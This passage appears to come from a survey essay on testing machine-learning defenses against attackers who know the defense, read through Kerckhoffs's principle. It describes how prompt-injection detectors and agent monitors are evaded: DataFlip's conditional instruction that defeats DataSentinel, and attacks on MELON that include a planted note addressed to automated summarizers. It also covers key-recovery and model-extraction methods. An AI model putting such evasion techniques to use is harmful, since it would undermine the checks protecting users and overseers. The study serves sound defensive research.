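A paper can assume an attacker who knows the defense without testing against one. Chai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that paraphrasing protects their classifier, but they test it with four published attacks that misspell words, substitute synonyms or rephrase sentences. Some of these attacks use the classifier's predictions to find the most important words, but as Chai and colleagues describe them, none has a step aimed at the paraphrasing. On a dataset of rumors, the most successful of the four got past the unprotected classifier in 74.95% of attempts and past the same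 classifier with paraphrasing in 31.91%, a real improvement against these attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also extend the principle to the attacker's resources, citing Kerckhoffs's article there as well as in support of attackers who adapt their strategy to the design of the defense. They write that security researchers normally assume an adversary who knows the design and has "sufficient computational power", so that a test reflects the strength of the defense and not the limits of the attacker. They accept defenses that rely on a computation beyond the reach of current technology, as ciphers do, but not defenses that a fixed amount of ordinary hardware can break, such as a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours.

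### What the 1883 text supports

The exception for the key is easy to miss because the famous second requirement, that the system can safely fall into enemy hands, doesn't mention a key. Read alone, it could mean that everything should be public. The third requirement, that users can memorize the key and change it, rules this out, since they would have no reason to do either if the enemy was allowed to have the key. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to a modern reprint of Kerckhoffs's article, says that the second requirement gets all the publicity and that people often forget the part about replacing keys. Kerckhoffs's article as a whole therefore doesn't support the reading in Chai and colleagues.

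The case for computing power is better, though it depends on a different requirement. Kerckhoffs's first requirement, that a cipher be undecipherable in practice, assumes an enemy who works hard with the means available and still fails. Nasr and colleagues are close to its spirit when they dismiss defenses that a day of computing can defeat. But Kerckhoffs kept this requirement separate from secrecy. Slides from a meeting of ARCSI, a French association of cipher and information-security specialists, quote a passage in which he praises a new system as completely indecipherable, simple and in no need of secrecy, listing these as separate virtues. A cipher could lose nothing by being known to the enemy and still be too weak to meet the first requirement.

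Kerckhoffs's article gives no basis for assuming an attacker with unlimited computing power. He accepted that a practical field cipher couldn't be mathematically undecipherable, so an enemy with unlimited power would break every cipher he was prepared to recommend. Shannon's perfect secrecy is a better precedent, since it holds however much the enemy computes. Nasr and colleagues make a more moderate assumption, for which modern cryptography is a better source than Kerckhoffs. As they note, cryptographers typically define security against all attackers who stay within a stated computational limit.

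Kerckhoffs doesn't discuss adaptation either, but he hardly needed to, since a codebreaker who captures a cipher studies that cipher. Running unadjusted stock attacks on a new machine-learning defense is like capturing one cipher and attacking it only with methods prepared for another. Requiring attackers to adapt adds to the 1883 text, but the addition is reasonable, because an enemy who has the design and doesn't use it is little more dangerous than one who never captured it.

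## What could serve as the key in a machine-learning defense

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lets a defender keep a secret from the attacker only if the secret is easy to replace and queries to the system reveal nothing about it.

A cryptographic key passes both tests, and it is also something an attacker needs. Someone who knows everything about a good cipher except the key can do almost nothing with that knowledge. Secrets in machine learning often lack this last property. A defender may be able to change a secret in a second and keep every attacker from learning it, but the defense can still fail because the attack works without the secret.

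### Model weights

The weights are the obvious thing to hide, since many companies that sell access to a model already keep them private. Replacing them requires retraining the model, which might take minutes for a spam filter but can take months and a great deal of money for a large language model.

Queries also reveal something about the weights. The simplest case is a linear classifier that returns its raw score:

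$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

An attacker who sends an input of all zeros gets back $b$. For an input with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the model returns $w_i + b$, and subtracting $b$ gives $w_i$. Recovering a whole classifier of 28-by-28-pixel images therefore takes 785 queries, one for $b$ and one for each of the 784 pixels. A deep network is much harder to recover exactly, but the attacker doesn't need an exact copy. As Papernot argued, a substitute trained on the model's answers can be good enough to build attacks that also work on the original.

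Retraining a model is also a poor substitute for changing a key, because adversarial inputs built on the old weights may still work on the new ones. At the rates Goodfellow and colleagues measured between two digit classifiers, an attacker with 20 such inputs would expect four to eight to keep working. Those two classifiers had learned in different ways, whereas a defender who repeats the same training will probably get a model more similar to the old one, which makes transfer easier.

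Retraining a model protects it better against some attacker goals than others. Taran and colleagues note that inputs designed to produce one particular wrong answer are much harder to transfer between models than inputs that only need to produce some error. This doesn't help a malware detector much, because it has only two answers, and any error on a malicious program is the one the attacker wants. Hidden weights may still be a serious practical obstacle, but changing them doesn't reset the attacker's progress the way a new key does.

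### Training data

A defender could try to hide the training data instead, but it is often already exposed. Many researchers train on public datasets, and an eavesdropper like the one Kloft and Laskov imagined sees nearly the same traffic as the detector. Private data can also leak through a classifier's answers, which depend on it.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* shows this with a toy problem. Every input has $N$ features that are either present or absent. The defender has one legitimate training example with all the features and one malicious example with none. The attacker sends random inputs and sees which ones the classifier accepts. With ten features, two possible classifiers compare as follows:

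| What the classifier accepts | Chance that a random input gets through | Chance that an accepted input is identical to the legitimate example |
|---|---|---|
| Only inputs with all ten features | 1 in 1,024 | Certain |
| Any input with one particular feature | 1 in 2 | 1 in 512 |

The defender has to choose between keeping attackers out and keeping the data secret. The strict classifier is much harder to get past, but anyone who does so learns exactly what the legitimate data looks like, while the lax classifier accepts half of all random inputs but reveals very little about the data.

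Training data is also hard to replace once an attacker has it. If the attacker can copy a legitimate example perfectly, the defender has no way to tell the two classes apart, and retraining on the same data won't help. The defender has to find new features and collect new examples, which is slow, so training data does badly on both tests.

As a compromise, the same paper proposes hiding how important the different features are, so that even a successful attacker doesn't know enough to imitate legitimate inputs completely. The defender can then notice the attack and retrain on features that the attacker got wrong. These features work like spare keys, but the supply is limited by the number of informative features, while a cryptographer can always generate new keys.

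### A fixed hidden transformation

Another option is to apply a secret change to the input or output and use the same one every time. Carlini and colleagues describe a version that doesn't work. The defender adds a fixed random vector $s$ to the output of a classifier $f$. Generating a new $s$ takes no time, so the secret is easy to replace. However, if the attacker knows $f$ and receives the altered output $g(x)$, one query reveals the secret:

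$$s = g(x) - f(x)$$

For example, if $f$ gives an image the scores (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the system returns (1.3, 1.4, −0.8), then $s$ is (−0.7, 0.9, 0.2). The attacker can subtract $s$ from every later answer.

Returning only the winning label slows this down but doesn't stop it. The label depends only on the differences between the entries of $s$. An attacker who knows $f$ can pick inputs on which two labels nearly tie, see which one wins, and halve the range of possible differences each time. If a difference lies in a range 16 units wide, ten queries narrow the range to 1/64 of a unit. A classifier with ten labels has nine differences to find, so about 90 queries are enough if the attacker can find suitable inputs.

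#### KIDS and Anagram

Some designers of intrusion detectors took the idea of a key more literally. They worried about mimicry, in which an attacker who knows what a detector measures pads a malicious packet until those measurements look normal. In *KIDS*, Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) presented a keyed detector and justified its key by citing Kerckhoffs, Shannon, and Saltzer and Schroeder's open-design principle.

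KIDS splits the contents of a packet into words and learns which words normally appear and which follow one another. The key is the set of characters that separate the words. If the slash and the full stop are in the key, "/index.html" splits into "index" and "html". If the key contains the letter "e" instead, it splits into "/ind" and "x.html". The method is public, but each installation has its own key and so learns its own model. In tests on web traffic, the detector worked equally well with different keys, so a defender can replace a key by choosing new characters and training the detector again.

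Five years later, *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) presented attacks that recover the key. A byte can take 256 values, so there are $2^{256}$ possible sets of separators, far more than the number of 128-bit keys, but an attacker may be able to test each byte separately. In a simplified version, the attacker has a string that the detector treats as a normal word and can tell which packets the detector blocks. The attacker sends many copies of that string joined by one candidate byte. If the byte is in the key, the detector splits the packet into familiar words. Otherwise, it reads the packet as one long, unfamiliar word. Trying every byte this way takes 256 packets. With a good cipher, by contrast, a codebreaker who guesses 127 of the 128 key bits correctly gets no sign of being close.

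A similar scheme had a worse flaw. Anagram, another detector, learns the short byte sequences that occur in normal traffic and scores a packet by the share of its sequences that are new. To make mimicry harder, its designers suggested processing packets through a secret random mask. *Randomized anagram revisited* shows that an attacker who can send inputs of their choice for a short time can recover the mask, and that evasion is then easier than it would have been without any randomization. A leaked cipher key, by contrast, leaves a message only as exposed as it would have been without encryption. The paper also suggests a simple countermeasure to the recovery attack.

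#### A secret order for the pixels

Taran and colleagues built their image defense around a key because they thought a defender needs some advantage in information. They observed that in most defenses the attacker knows as much as the defender or can easily find it out. They also argued that every secure algorithm has a secret, so defenses meant to survive white-box attacks are unlikely to find much practical use. This argument takes the comparison with ciphers too far, since adversarial training uses no secret, and neither do the limits that Kloft and Laskov proved for their traffic detector.

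Taran and colleagues' defense uses a secret pixel order as the key. It shuffles every image into that order before passing it to a classifier trained only on images shuffled the same way. The attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can see the classifier's answer to any input, but doesn't have the key and can't see the shuffled image. Taran and colleagues call this a "gray-box" scenario.

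The experiments used two attacks with published code, the fast gradient sign method and a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The table gives the percentage of errors on 1,000 test images. The Carlini and Wagner attack has three versions, and the table shows results for the one that did best against the keyed classifier.

| Images and attack | Ordinary classifier, no attack | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Keyed classifier, no attack | Keyed classifier, attacked |
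|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fast gradient sign | 1.0 | 92.1 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| Digits, Carlini and Wagner | 1.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Clothing, fast gradient sign | 8.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 27.5 |
| Clothing, Carlini and Wagner | 7.5 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack, which always fooled the ordinary classifier, barely affected the keyed one on pictures of clothing. This is probably due more to the test than to the defense. Taran and colleagues seem to have built the attacks on the ordinary classifier and then tried the images on the keyed one. The attack makes the smallest change that fools the model it was built on, so the images may fail on a model that differs even slightly. An attacker who expected a different model would accept a larger change, and the attack has a setting for this.

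The key is the order in which the system shuffles an image's 784 pixels. There are about $2^{6400}$ possible orders, so Taran and colleagues are right that nobody could try them all, but an attacker doesn't need to. If the system returns its scores, an attacker can brighten one pixel slightly, darken it slightly, and compare the two sets of scores. Doing this for all 784 pixels takes 1,568 queries and gives an estimate of the gradient with respect to the original, unshuffled image, because the shuffling happens inside the system and already affects the scores. If the system returns only labels, the attacker needs a more sophisticated method and more queries. Taran and colleagues mention an existing attack that needs no access to gradients, but they left tests of such attacks to future work.

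Replacing the key also requires retraining, because a classifier trained on one arrangement of pixels is useless with another. Taran and colleagues recommend giving each classifier its own key, for instance one per self-driving car. They admit that this complicates training, but it limits the damage if somebody takes a car apart and finds its key. They also concede that an attacker who could observe the shuffled image would easily discover the key, so they assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip. The Mifare researchers showed that a chip on public sale may not protect its contents very well.

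### Fresh randomness

Carlini and colleagues readily accept one kind of secret, randomness that the system generates anew for each input. For example, a defense might add random noise to every image before classifying it. The attacker can know how the noise is distributed, but not which noise the next image will get. Fresh randomness easily passes both tests, because the system replaces the secret for every input and an attacker can't learn the next draw from the answers to old queries.

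The difficulty is that the attacker may not need to know the draw. Suppose that an adversarial input succeeds with probability 0.02, because only one random draw in 50 leaves it working. If the attacker can keep trying and each draw is independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^k$$

If each independent attempt against a randomized defense succeeds with probability 0.02, the attacker's chance of at least one success is just over a half after 35 attempts and about 0.87 after 100, since $0.98^{100}$ is about 0.13. By contrast, 100 different guesses at a 128-bit key have a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ of including the right one. Both secrets are random and unknown to the attacker, but a cipher key must be guessed exactly, whereas the attack works on 2% of the defense's random draws.

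To keep an attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts below one in a million, a defender would have to get the chance per attempt down to about $10^{-8}$. Nobody could confirm such a figure just by running the attack, since that would take hundreds of millions of trials. The attacker may also be able to raise the chance per attempt above 0.02. The distribution of the noise is public, so someone with a copy of the model can simulate thousands of draws offline and adjust the input until it survives as many as possible.

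Randomness can help the attacker. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* describes an old proposal for a filter that gives the correct answer with probability 0.8, to confuse anyone probing it. A spam message that the filter would otherwise always catch now gets through one time in five. If the spammer sends ten copies, there is an 89% chance that at least one arrives. The filter also makes more mistakes on ordinary mail.

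Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the system. An attacker can easily send 100 emails, but someone trying to fool a camera at a border gate may get only one or two attempts before a guard becomes suspicious, so a 2% attack success rate might be acceptable there. A defender who relies on a limit on attempts should count it as part of the defense and check that it holds, for example when the attacker opens many accounts.

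### A hidden prompt: DataSentinel

With a language model, the secret could also be text that the defender puts in the prompt and the attacker can't see. The defender can easily write new text, but keeping it secret is less certain because attackers can sometimes get a model to print its instructions. The PLeak attack automates this by searching for text that makes an application reveal the developer's prompt.

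Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, designed a detector for prompt injection that makes the hidden text short and random, much like a real key. They cite the cryptographic convention directly. The attacker in their threat model knows the application, the detector's weights and the wording of its instruction, and lacks only the secret key. The detector checks a piece of untrusted text, such as a web page, in three steps:

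1. The defender picks a random string as the key. In the experiments it had seven characters.
2. The defender asks a language model, called the detection model, to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the untrusted text.
3. If the detection model's answer contains the key, the text counts as clean and goes on to the model that does the user's work. If the key is missing, the detector flags the text.

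An injected instruction is meant to distract the detection model from its simple job of repeating the key. This works well only if the model is easy to distract, so Liu and colleagues trained it to be more vulnerable to prompt injection. They alternated between searching for injected text that evaded the current detector and adjusting the detector to catch that text, while teaching it to repeat the key when the text was clean. Three rounds were enough, and the training took about three hours on one graphics processor.

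They also tested attacks designed for their detector. In the most sophisticated one, the attacker doesn't know the real key but generates substitute keys and optimizes the injected text so that the detection model will repeat whichever key it has received. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of adaptive attacks on most tasks, but it missed 87% when the application's job was sentiment analysis and the attacker wanted a sentiment analysis of different text. Liu and colleagues explain that in this case the attacker only has to inject misleading data, with no instruction, and they concede that such attacks are very hard to detect.

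The key does very well on both tests. A key of seven capital letters has about eight billion possible values, and the defender could choose a new one for every web page. An attacker who sees only the application's final answers has little chance of learning it.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found that the attacker doesn't have to learn the key. The key and the attacker's text are in the same prompt, so the attacker can tell the detection model to use the key without knowing it. Their attack, DataFlip, plants an instruction to repeat the secret string if the prompt asks for it, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detection model sees the request and repeats the key, so the text passes as clean. The application's main model never receives the request, so it carries out the attacker's task.

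DataFlip did not need the models' weights or any automated search. In the best case for the attacker, the detector caught only 1.5% of the contaminated inputs, and the injected task succeeded up to 88% of the time. Training the detection model to be easily distracted weakened the defense, because the model also became more likely to obey the attacker's condition.

Liu and colleagues had tried nearly the same attack. One of their handwritten prompts told the model to repeat the designated text if asked to, and otherwise to follow the attacker. It mostly failed, but Choudhary and colleagues worded and arranged the condition differently, and their version worked. A tester can therefore have the right idea for an adaptive attack, try one version of it, and wrongly conclude that the defense can withstand the attack.

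The result from Nasr and colleagues is harder to attribute to a single trick. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its injected text made the application do a different job. The jobs were sentiment analysis and spam detection, and the attacker's job always differed from the application's, a setting in which Liu and colleagues had reported good results. The attack got past DataSentinel in every case, and the redirected application did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. One successful text was an instruction to decide whether a message was spam and to treat its sentiment as a clue, which reads more like a clarification of the task than an attempt to take it over.

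### A hidden second run: MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, protect AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. Their defense starts from the observation that once an injected instruction has taken over an agent, its next action no longer depends much on what the user asked for. MELON tests this by running the agent twice. Whenever a tool returns some text and the agent is about to act, the following happens:

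1. The agent chooses its next action as usual, based on the user's request and everything that the tools have returned.
2. A second run of the same model gets the tool results but not the user's request. It receives a neutral one instead, for example: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
3. MELON stores every tool call that the second run tries to make.
4. MELON compares the agent's planned tool calls with all the stored ones. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent before the call goes through.

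Suppose a user asks for a summary of tomorrow's appointments, and one calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger. If the agent follows the instruction, both runs will try to send the email, and the second run's attempt can only have come from the calendar entry. If the agent ignores the instruction, the first run won't contain the call and MELON lets the agent continue. MELON needs to store the second run's calls because that run has no other task and may carry out the injected instruction several steps before the agent does.

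Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with four standard ways of wording an injection. The average attack success rate fell from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B. The defense roughly doubles the number of model calls. It also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, from 80.41% to 68.04%.

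Zhu and colleagues don't describe MELON's neutral request as a key, and they print an example of it in their paper. Nasr and colleagues still class MELON as a secret-knowledge defense, because it works only if the attacker doesn't plan for the second run. The wording of the request is easy to replace. When Zhu and colleagues tried a paraphrase, or a request for sentiment analysis, grammar checking or translation, the success rate of the strongest standard attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%.

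To test how much MELON relied on secrecy, Nasr and colleagues attacked it with and without knowledge of the defense, using Llama-3.3-70B. Without that knowledge, their automated search succeeded in 76% of attempts because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful tool call only when the user's request was present. When the search had full knowledge of the paper and the code, the rate rose to 95%. The successful text in their example included a note telling any automated system summarizing the file to disregard the instructions and summarize the first paragraph.

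Hiding the defense from this attacker lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded. Changing the neutral request wouldn't necessarily lower the rate again once the attacker knew the design. An attacker who expects a second run can write a condition that covers summaries, translations and grammar checks, or tell the agent to act only if the user's actual request is in the prompt.

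Some successful attacks did not depend on the neutral request. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON in their own tests and found that 72.73% aimed to make the agent write something, such as a recommendation to buy an expensive product. MELON checks only tool calls, so it would have missed these attacks however well the defender hid the second run.

Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses many neutral requests. Each of $n$ requests produces its own second run, and the defense raises an alarm if the average similarity to the agent's planned action is above a threshold $\theta$. If $\mu$ is the expected similarity during an attack, the chance of missing the attack is at most

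$$e^{-2n(\mu - \theta)^2}$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, this bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03% (the paper prints a slightly lower figure). The guarantee holds only if $\mu$ is greater than $\theta$, and the attacker can strongly influence $\mu$. A conditional instruction that keeps the second runs from making the harmful call lowers the similarity in all of them. If it lowers $\mu$ to 0.3, the same inequality limits the chance that the 100 runs catch the attack to about 0.03%.

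## The argument for testing against an attacker who knows the defense

Few of the secrets in machine-learning defenses work like a cryptographic key, so a tester usually has little reason to withhold anything from a simulated attacker. The case for giving that attacker full knowledge of the defense rests on four premises:

1. A defender can't count on keeping the method of a defense secret.
2. The attacker chooses an attack after the defender has chosen a defense.
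3. Extra knowledge only adds to the attacks that an attacker can carry out, so success with perfect knowledge is an upper bound on success with less.
4. A claim of robustness says that no attack within the threat model works, and researchers can test it only by trying hard to refute it.

### Can the method stay secret?

The first premise comes from cryptography, and Carlini and colleagues apply it even to defenses that attackers can only query.

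For a defense in a research paper, the premise that attackers will know the defense is true almost by definition, because the paper describes the method and often comes with code. For a company's unpublished filter, the premise is a prediction that may turn out wrong, at least for a while. But the argument holds even if some methods never leak. If a defense works only while attackers don't know about it, its test result holds only for that long, and no test of the defense can show how long that will be.

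### The attacker moves second

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other side sees it before responding. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes a version in which a defender chooses the parameters of a model, and an attacker observes them and alters the data in whatever way benefits the attacker most. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible model, then chooses the model that does best given that response.

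Let $s(d,a)$ be the attack success rate of attack $a$ against defense $d$. The defender is looking for

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ s(d,a)$$

For each defense, the attacker picks the attack with the highest success rate, and the defender picks the defense for which that highest rate is lowest. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that a game of this form between a classifier and an attacker has a solution when the size of the weights is limited. In that solution, the classifier uses the weights with the lowest loss on the worst altered inputs, which are the weights adversarial training aims to find.

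A static evaluation reverses the order. The tester first fixes an attack $a_0$, and developers then look for the defense with the lowest $s(d,a_0)$. This score is never higher than $\max_a s(d,a)$, so a static test can overstate a defense's strength but never understate it. The overstatement would matter less if it were the same for every defense, because the ranking would still be right.

Suppose a company wants to protect an email assistant from prompt injection. It can use either a filter trained to recognize published injections or a rule that limits the assistant to the tools the user's request calls for. Suppose also that attackers have only two attacks: published injections, which they mostly use to make the assistant send email, and notes disguised as office policy, which they mostly use to make it delete files. All the figures are invented.

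| Defense | Published injections | Disguised notes | Attacker's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Tool rule | 40% | 20% | 40% |

In a static test with published injections, 2% of attacks succeed against the filter and 40% against the tool rule. When the attacker can choose the attack, the filter's rate rises to 90% and the tool rule's stays at 40%. A company that trusted the static test would install the filter, the worse defense, and expect 2% of attacks to succeed, when the real figure could be 90%.

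The same table shows what moving second is worth. If the attacker had to commit first and the company could then pick its defense, the attacker would choose the disguised notes and succeed 20% of the time. With the company committing first, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time. In general,

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{d}\ s(d,a)\ \le\ \min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ s(d,a)$$

so in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, responding is never worse than committing.

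A company could also choose between the defenses at random for each message. If it used the filter with probability 0.185 and the tool rule otherwise, either attack would succeed about 33% of the time. Fresh randomness passes both tests for a key, and here it lowers the attack success rate by seven points while the methods stay public.

One objection to the second premise is that defenders can respond too. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) describes a framework in which the attacker leads and the defender updates the model afterward. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies classifiers whose subjects change their behavior to get a better result, and shows that the decision-maker can lead or follow depending on how often it updates the classifier.

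So the premise is sound for a fixed defense, such as a published model or a filter that someone installs and never updates, but weaker for a service whose operators watch for attacks and patch it within hours. Even there, the operators respond only to attacks they have noticed, and a patch doesn't bring back a stolen file. The attacker can also respond to the patch. Someone who wants to count fast patching as part of the defense would have to test the whole service, including how long the operators take to notice an attack. A one-time test on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure any of that.

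### More knowledge only adds options

Let $A_K$ be the set of attacks that someone with knowledge $K$ can carry out. Someone who knows everything in $K$ and more, written $K'$, can still carry out every attack in $A_K$ by ignoring the extra information. Therefore

$$\max_{a \in A_K} s(d,a)\ \le\ \max_{a \in A_{K'}} s(d,a)$$

If the best attack with perfect knowledge succeeds 10% of the time, no attacker with the same resources and less knowledge can succeed more often. One test would then cover every less-informed attacker, so the defender wouldn't have to guess what real attackers know. But a defense that fails against an attacker with perfect knowledge may still stop one who knows less, and whether that is good enough depends on who the real attackers are.

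The third premise partly depends on the second, because in game theory extra information can hurt a player whose opponent reacts to it. A poker player with a marked deck, for example, gains little if everyone else notices and stops betting. This can't happen here if the defender has already committed.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum formalize the comparison by defining one source of information as dominating another if an efficient calculation can turn the first into the second. Someone with a model's weights can compute its scores, and someone with the scores can find the highest-scoring label. Likewise, knowing a defense and its parameters dominates knowing only how it works.

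Some attackers aren't comparable, such as one who has a classifier's weights but doesn't know about its detector and one who knows the detector but has no weights. Neither can work out what the other knows, so the inequality doesn't apply. A "white-box" test that leaves out the detector therefore sets no upper limit on what the second attacker can do. Someone relying on published attack results could easily assume that it does. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers, and none of the attacks used any information about a defense.

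The gap between the bound and a less-informed attacker's success rate varies widely. On undefended classifiers of everyday photographs, one method in their survey succeeded 97.82% of the time with the weights and 93.48% without them, when the attacker knew the training data and procedure. Two other methods that worked without the weights averaged 72.4% and 79.65%. None of the transfer attacks in their comparison was tested against a defended model.

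### The best attack and the one a tester finds

The weak point of the third premise is that the inequality compares the best possible attacks, but a tester only has the attacks that someone has built.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the gap explicit. Let $R(\theta)$ be the true worst-case loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\hat{R}(\theta,a)$ the loss that a tester measures with attack $a$. They define the model's obscurity to that attack as the difference:

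$$\text{obscurity}(\theta, a) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, a)$$

A model has high obscurity if the attack fails to find many of its adversarial inputs. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the true error, but the error measured with an attack, $\hat{R}$, can never be higher than the true adversarial error, $R$. Running more test images through the same weak attack doesn't close this gap.

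Now combine this with the inequality. Write $M_W$ for the success rate of the best white-box attack and $M_B$ for that of the best black-box attack, and use small letters for what a tester measured:

$$m_W \le M_W, \qquad m_B \le M_B \le M_W$$

None of this implies that $m_B \le m_W$ or that $M_B \le m_W$. A tester might measure 5% success with a white-box attack when the best one would succeed 80% of the time and an ordinary black-box attack 60%. The 5% is then a lower bound on the worst case, but a reader could easily mistake it for the upper bound that perfect knowledge is supposed to provide.

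Uesato and colleagues showed how large the gap can be with an attack that doesn't need the model's gradient. It nudges every pixel up or down at random, compares the model's outputs for that nudge and its opposite, and averages many such comparisons to estimate which way to move. Because it measures how the output changes over a real step, it can succeed where the exact gradient is useless. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, had 75% accuracy on small color photographs under its original evaluation and less than 10% under theirs. The accuracy of adversarial training was lower to begin with, at 47%, but hardly changed.

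The problem is worse for language models because attacks that use the weights don't work very well on them. Nasr and colleagues note that a well-known gradient-based attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text, which don't need the weights. Their automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while the people in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. The term "white-box" describes what the attacker could see, so a developer who reports that a language model withstood a white-box attack has revealed little about how good the attack was.

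### Nine defenses and an attacker without the weights

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether defenses that pass white-box tests also resist attackers with less access. It covered nine image defenses from 2018 or later, most of them presented at leading conferences. The original papers had mostly used white-box attacks, and only one had considered a black-box attacker who could both query the defense and use its training data.

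Their main attacker doesn't have the weights and works in four steps:

1. Send training images to the defended classifier and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a substitute network on those images and labels.
3. Change each image slightly in a direction that affects the substitute's answer, get the defense's label for the new image, and train again on the larger set.
4. Run six standard white-box attacks on the finished substitute and submit the results to the defense.

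They varied the attacker's share of the original training data from 1% to 100%. They also tried a weaker attacker who couldn't query the defense and had to train on the original labels. They scored each defense by subtracting the undefended network's accuracy on attacked images from the defended network's. They usually counted an improvement of less than 25 percentage points as marginal.

On each dataset, seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 points. On small color photographs, when the attacker had all the training data, the exceptions were Buffer Zones, which gained up to 66.7 points, and The Odds are Odd, which gained 31.9. On pictures of clothing, the exceptions were Buffer Zones and a defense that applies random transformations to the image.

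The table shows results on the color photographs for an attacker who has half the training data and uses the attack that Mahmood and colleagues used for most of their comparisons. The undefended network correctly classified 42.6% of the attacked images and 92.8% of the ordinary ones.

| Defense | How it works | Change on attacked images (points) | Change on ordinary images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
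| Buffer Zones (eight classifiers) | Rejects an image unless classifiers with different secret transformations agree | +52.1 | −17.1 |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise and checks how the scores move | +18.5 | −21.3 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms (one transformation) | Alters the image at random first | +5.1 | −7.5 |
| Feature Distillation | Compresses the image in a special way | −1.0 | −21.5 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and reconstructs the image | −6.7 | −4.1 |
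| Distribution Classifier | Classifies many random versions together | −11.7 | −9.2 |
| Error Correcting Codes | Changes how the network encodes its answer | −14.5 | −3.7 |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to disagree in their errors | −19.9 | +1.5 |
| k-Winner-Take-All | Uses a discontinuous function inside the network | −24.1 | −5.3 |

Six of the nine did worse than no defense in this test. K-Winner-Take-All is the most instructive, because its discontinuous function blocks white-box attacks by masking the gradient. Its designers reported that it also did better than ordinary networks against attacks built on a substitute model, but here it classified only 18.5% of the attacked images correctly. Mahmood and colleagues blame part of its weakness on differences between the software libraries they used, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary images too.

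They conclude that the rule from cryptology, that a defense secure against white-box attackers is also secure against black-box ones, does not always hold in machine learning. A defense can pass a white-box test and fail a black-box one, but the rule still holds for attackers, since someone with the weights can also run the whole four-step procedure. Other researchers had already found stronger white-box attacks on at least four of the nine defenses. The study therefore supports the third premise and shows why testers can't rely on it without checking their attacks.

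Buffer Zones did best in the study, but that result also needs some caution because the study did not properly test the defense against an attacker with perfect knowledge of it. Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd can reject an image as suspicious, and the study's attacker discards rejected images instead of learning from them. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether using them would make the attack stronger. The transformations in Buffer Zones are also fixed secrets, and attackers have extracted such secrets from other defenses. Three of the four people who wrote the study had also helped design Buffer Zones, and the attack follows the setup from their earlier paper.

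### Testing the attack

Mahmood and colleagues want future defenses to be tested against at least white-box and adaptive black-box attacks. Comparing the results of the two can expose gradient masking, but it can't catch every fault, because both attacks could be weak.

Uesato and colleagues suggest a useful way to think about the problem. Instead of asking whether a model has adversarial inputs, a tester can ask whether the evaluation would have found them if they existed. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that help answer this:

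| Check | Sign of a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| Let the attacker change the image without limit | The attack still fails on some images |
| Double the number of steps | The attack succeeds more often, so it had stopped too early |
| Compare a many-step attack with a one-step attack | The one-step attack does better |
| Try hundreds of thousands of random changes on some images | Random search finds adversarial inputs that the attack missed |
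| Fix the random choices in a randomized defense | The attack fails even though nothing is random any more |
| Run a new attack on a model already known to be weak | The weak model survives |

The unlimited-change check works because the correct result is known in advance. An attacker who can move every pixel by half of its full range can turn any picture solid gray, and no classifier can do better than guessing on a solid gray picture. If a paper reports accuracy better than guessing, something is wrong with the attack.

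Carlini and colleagues warn that a defense can pass every item on their checklist and still be ineffective, and that some of the strongest defenses they knew of didn't satisfy all of it. For language models, Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human attackers the details of every defense in the system, and advise academics to spend time trying to break their own defense by hand.

### Trying to refute a claim that no attack works

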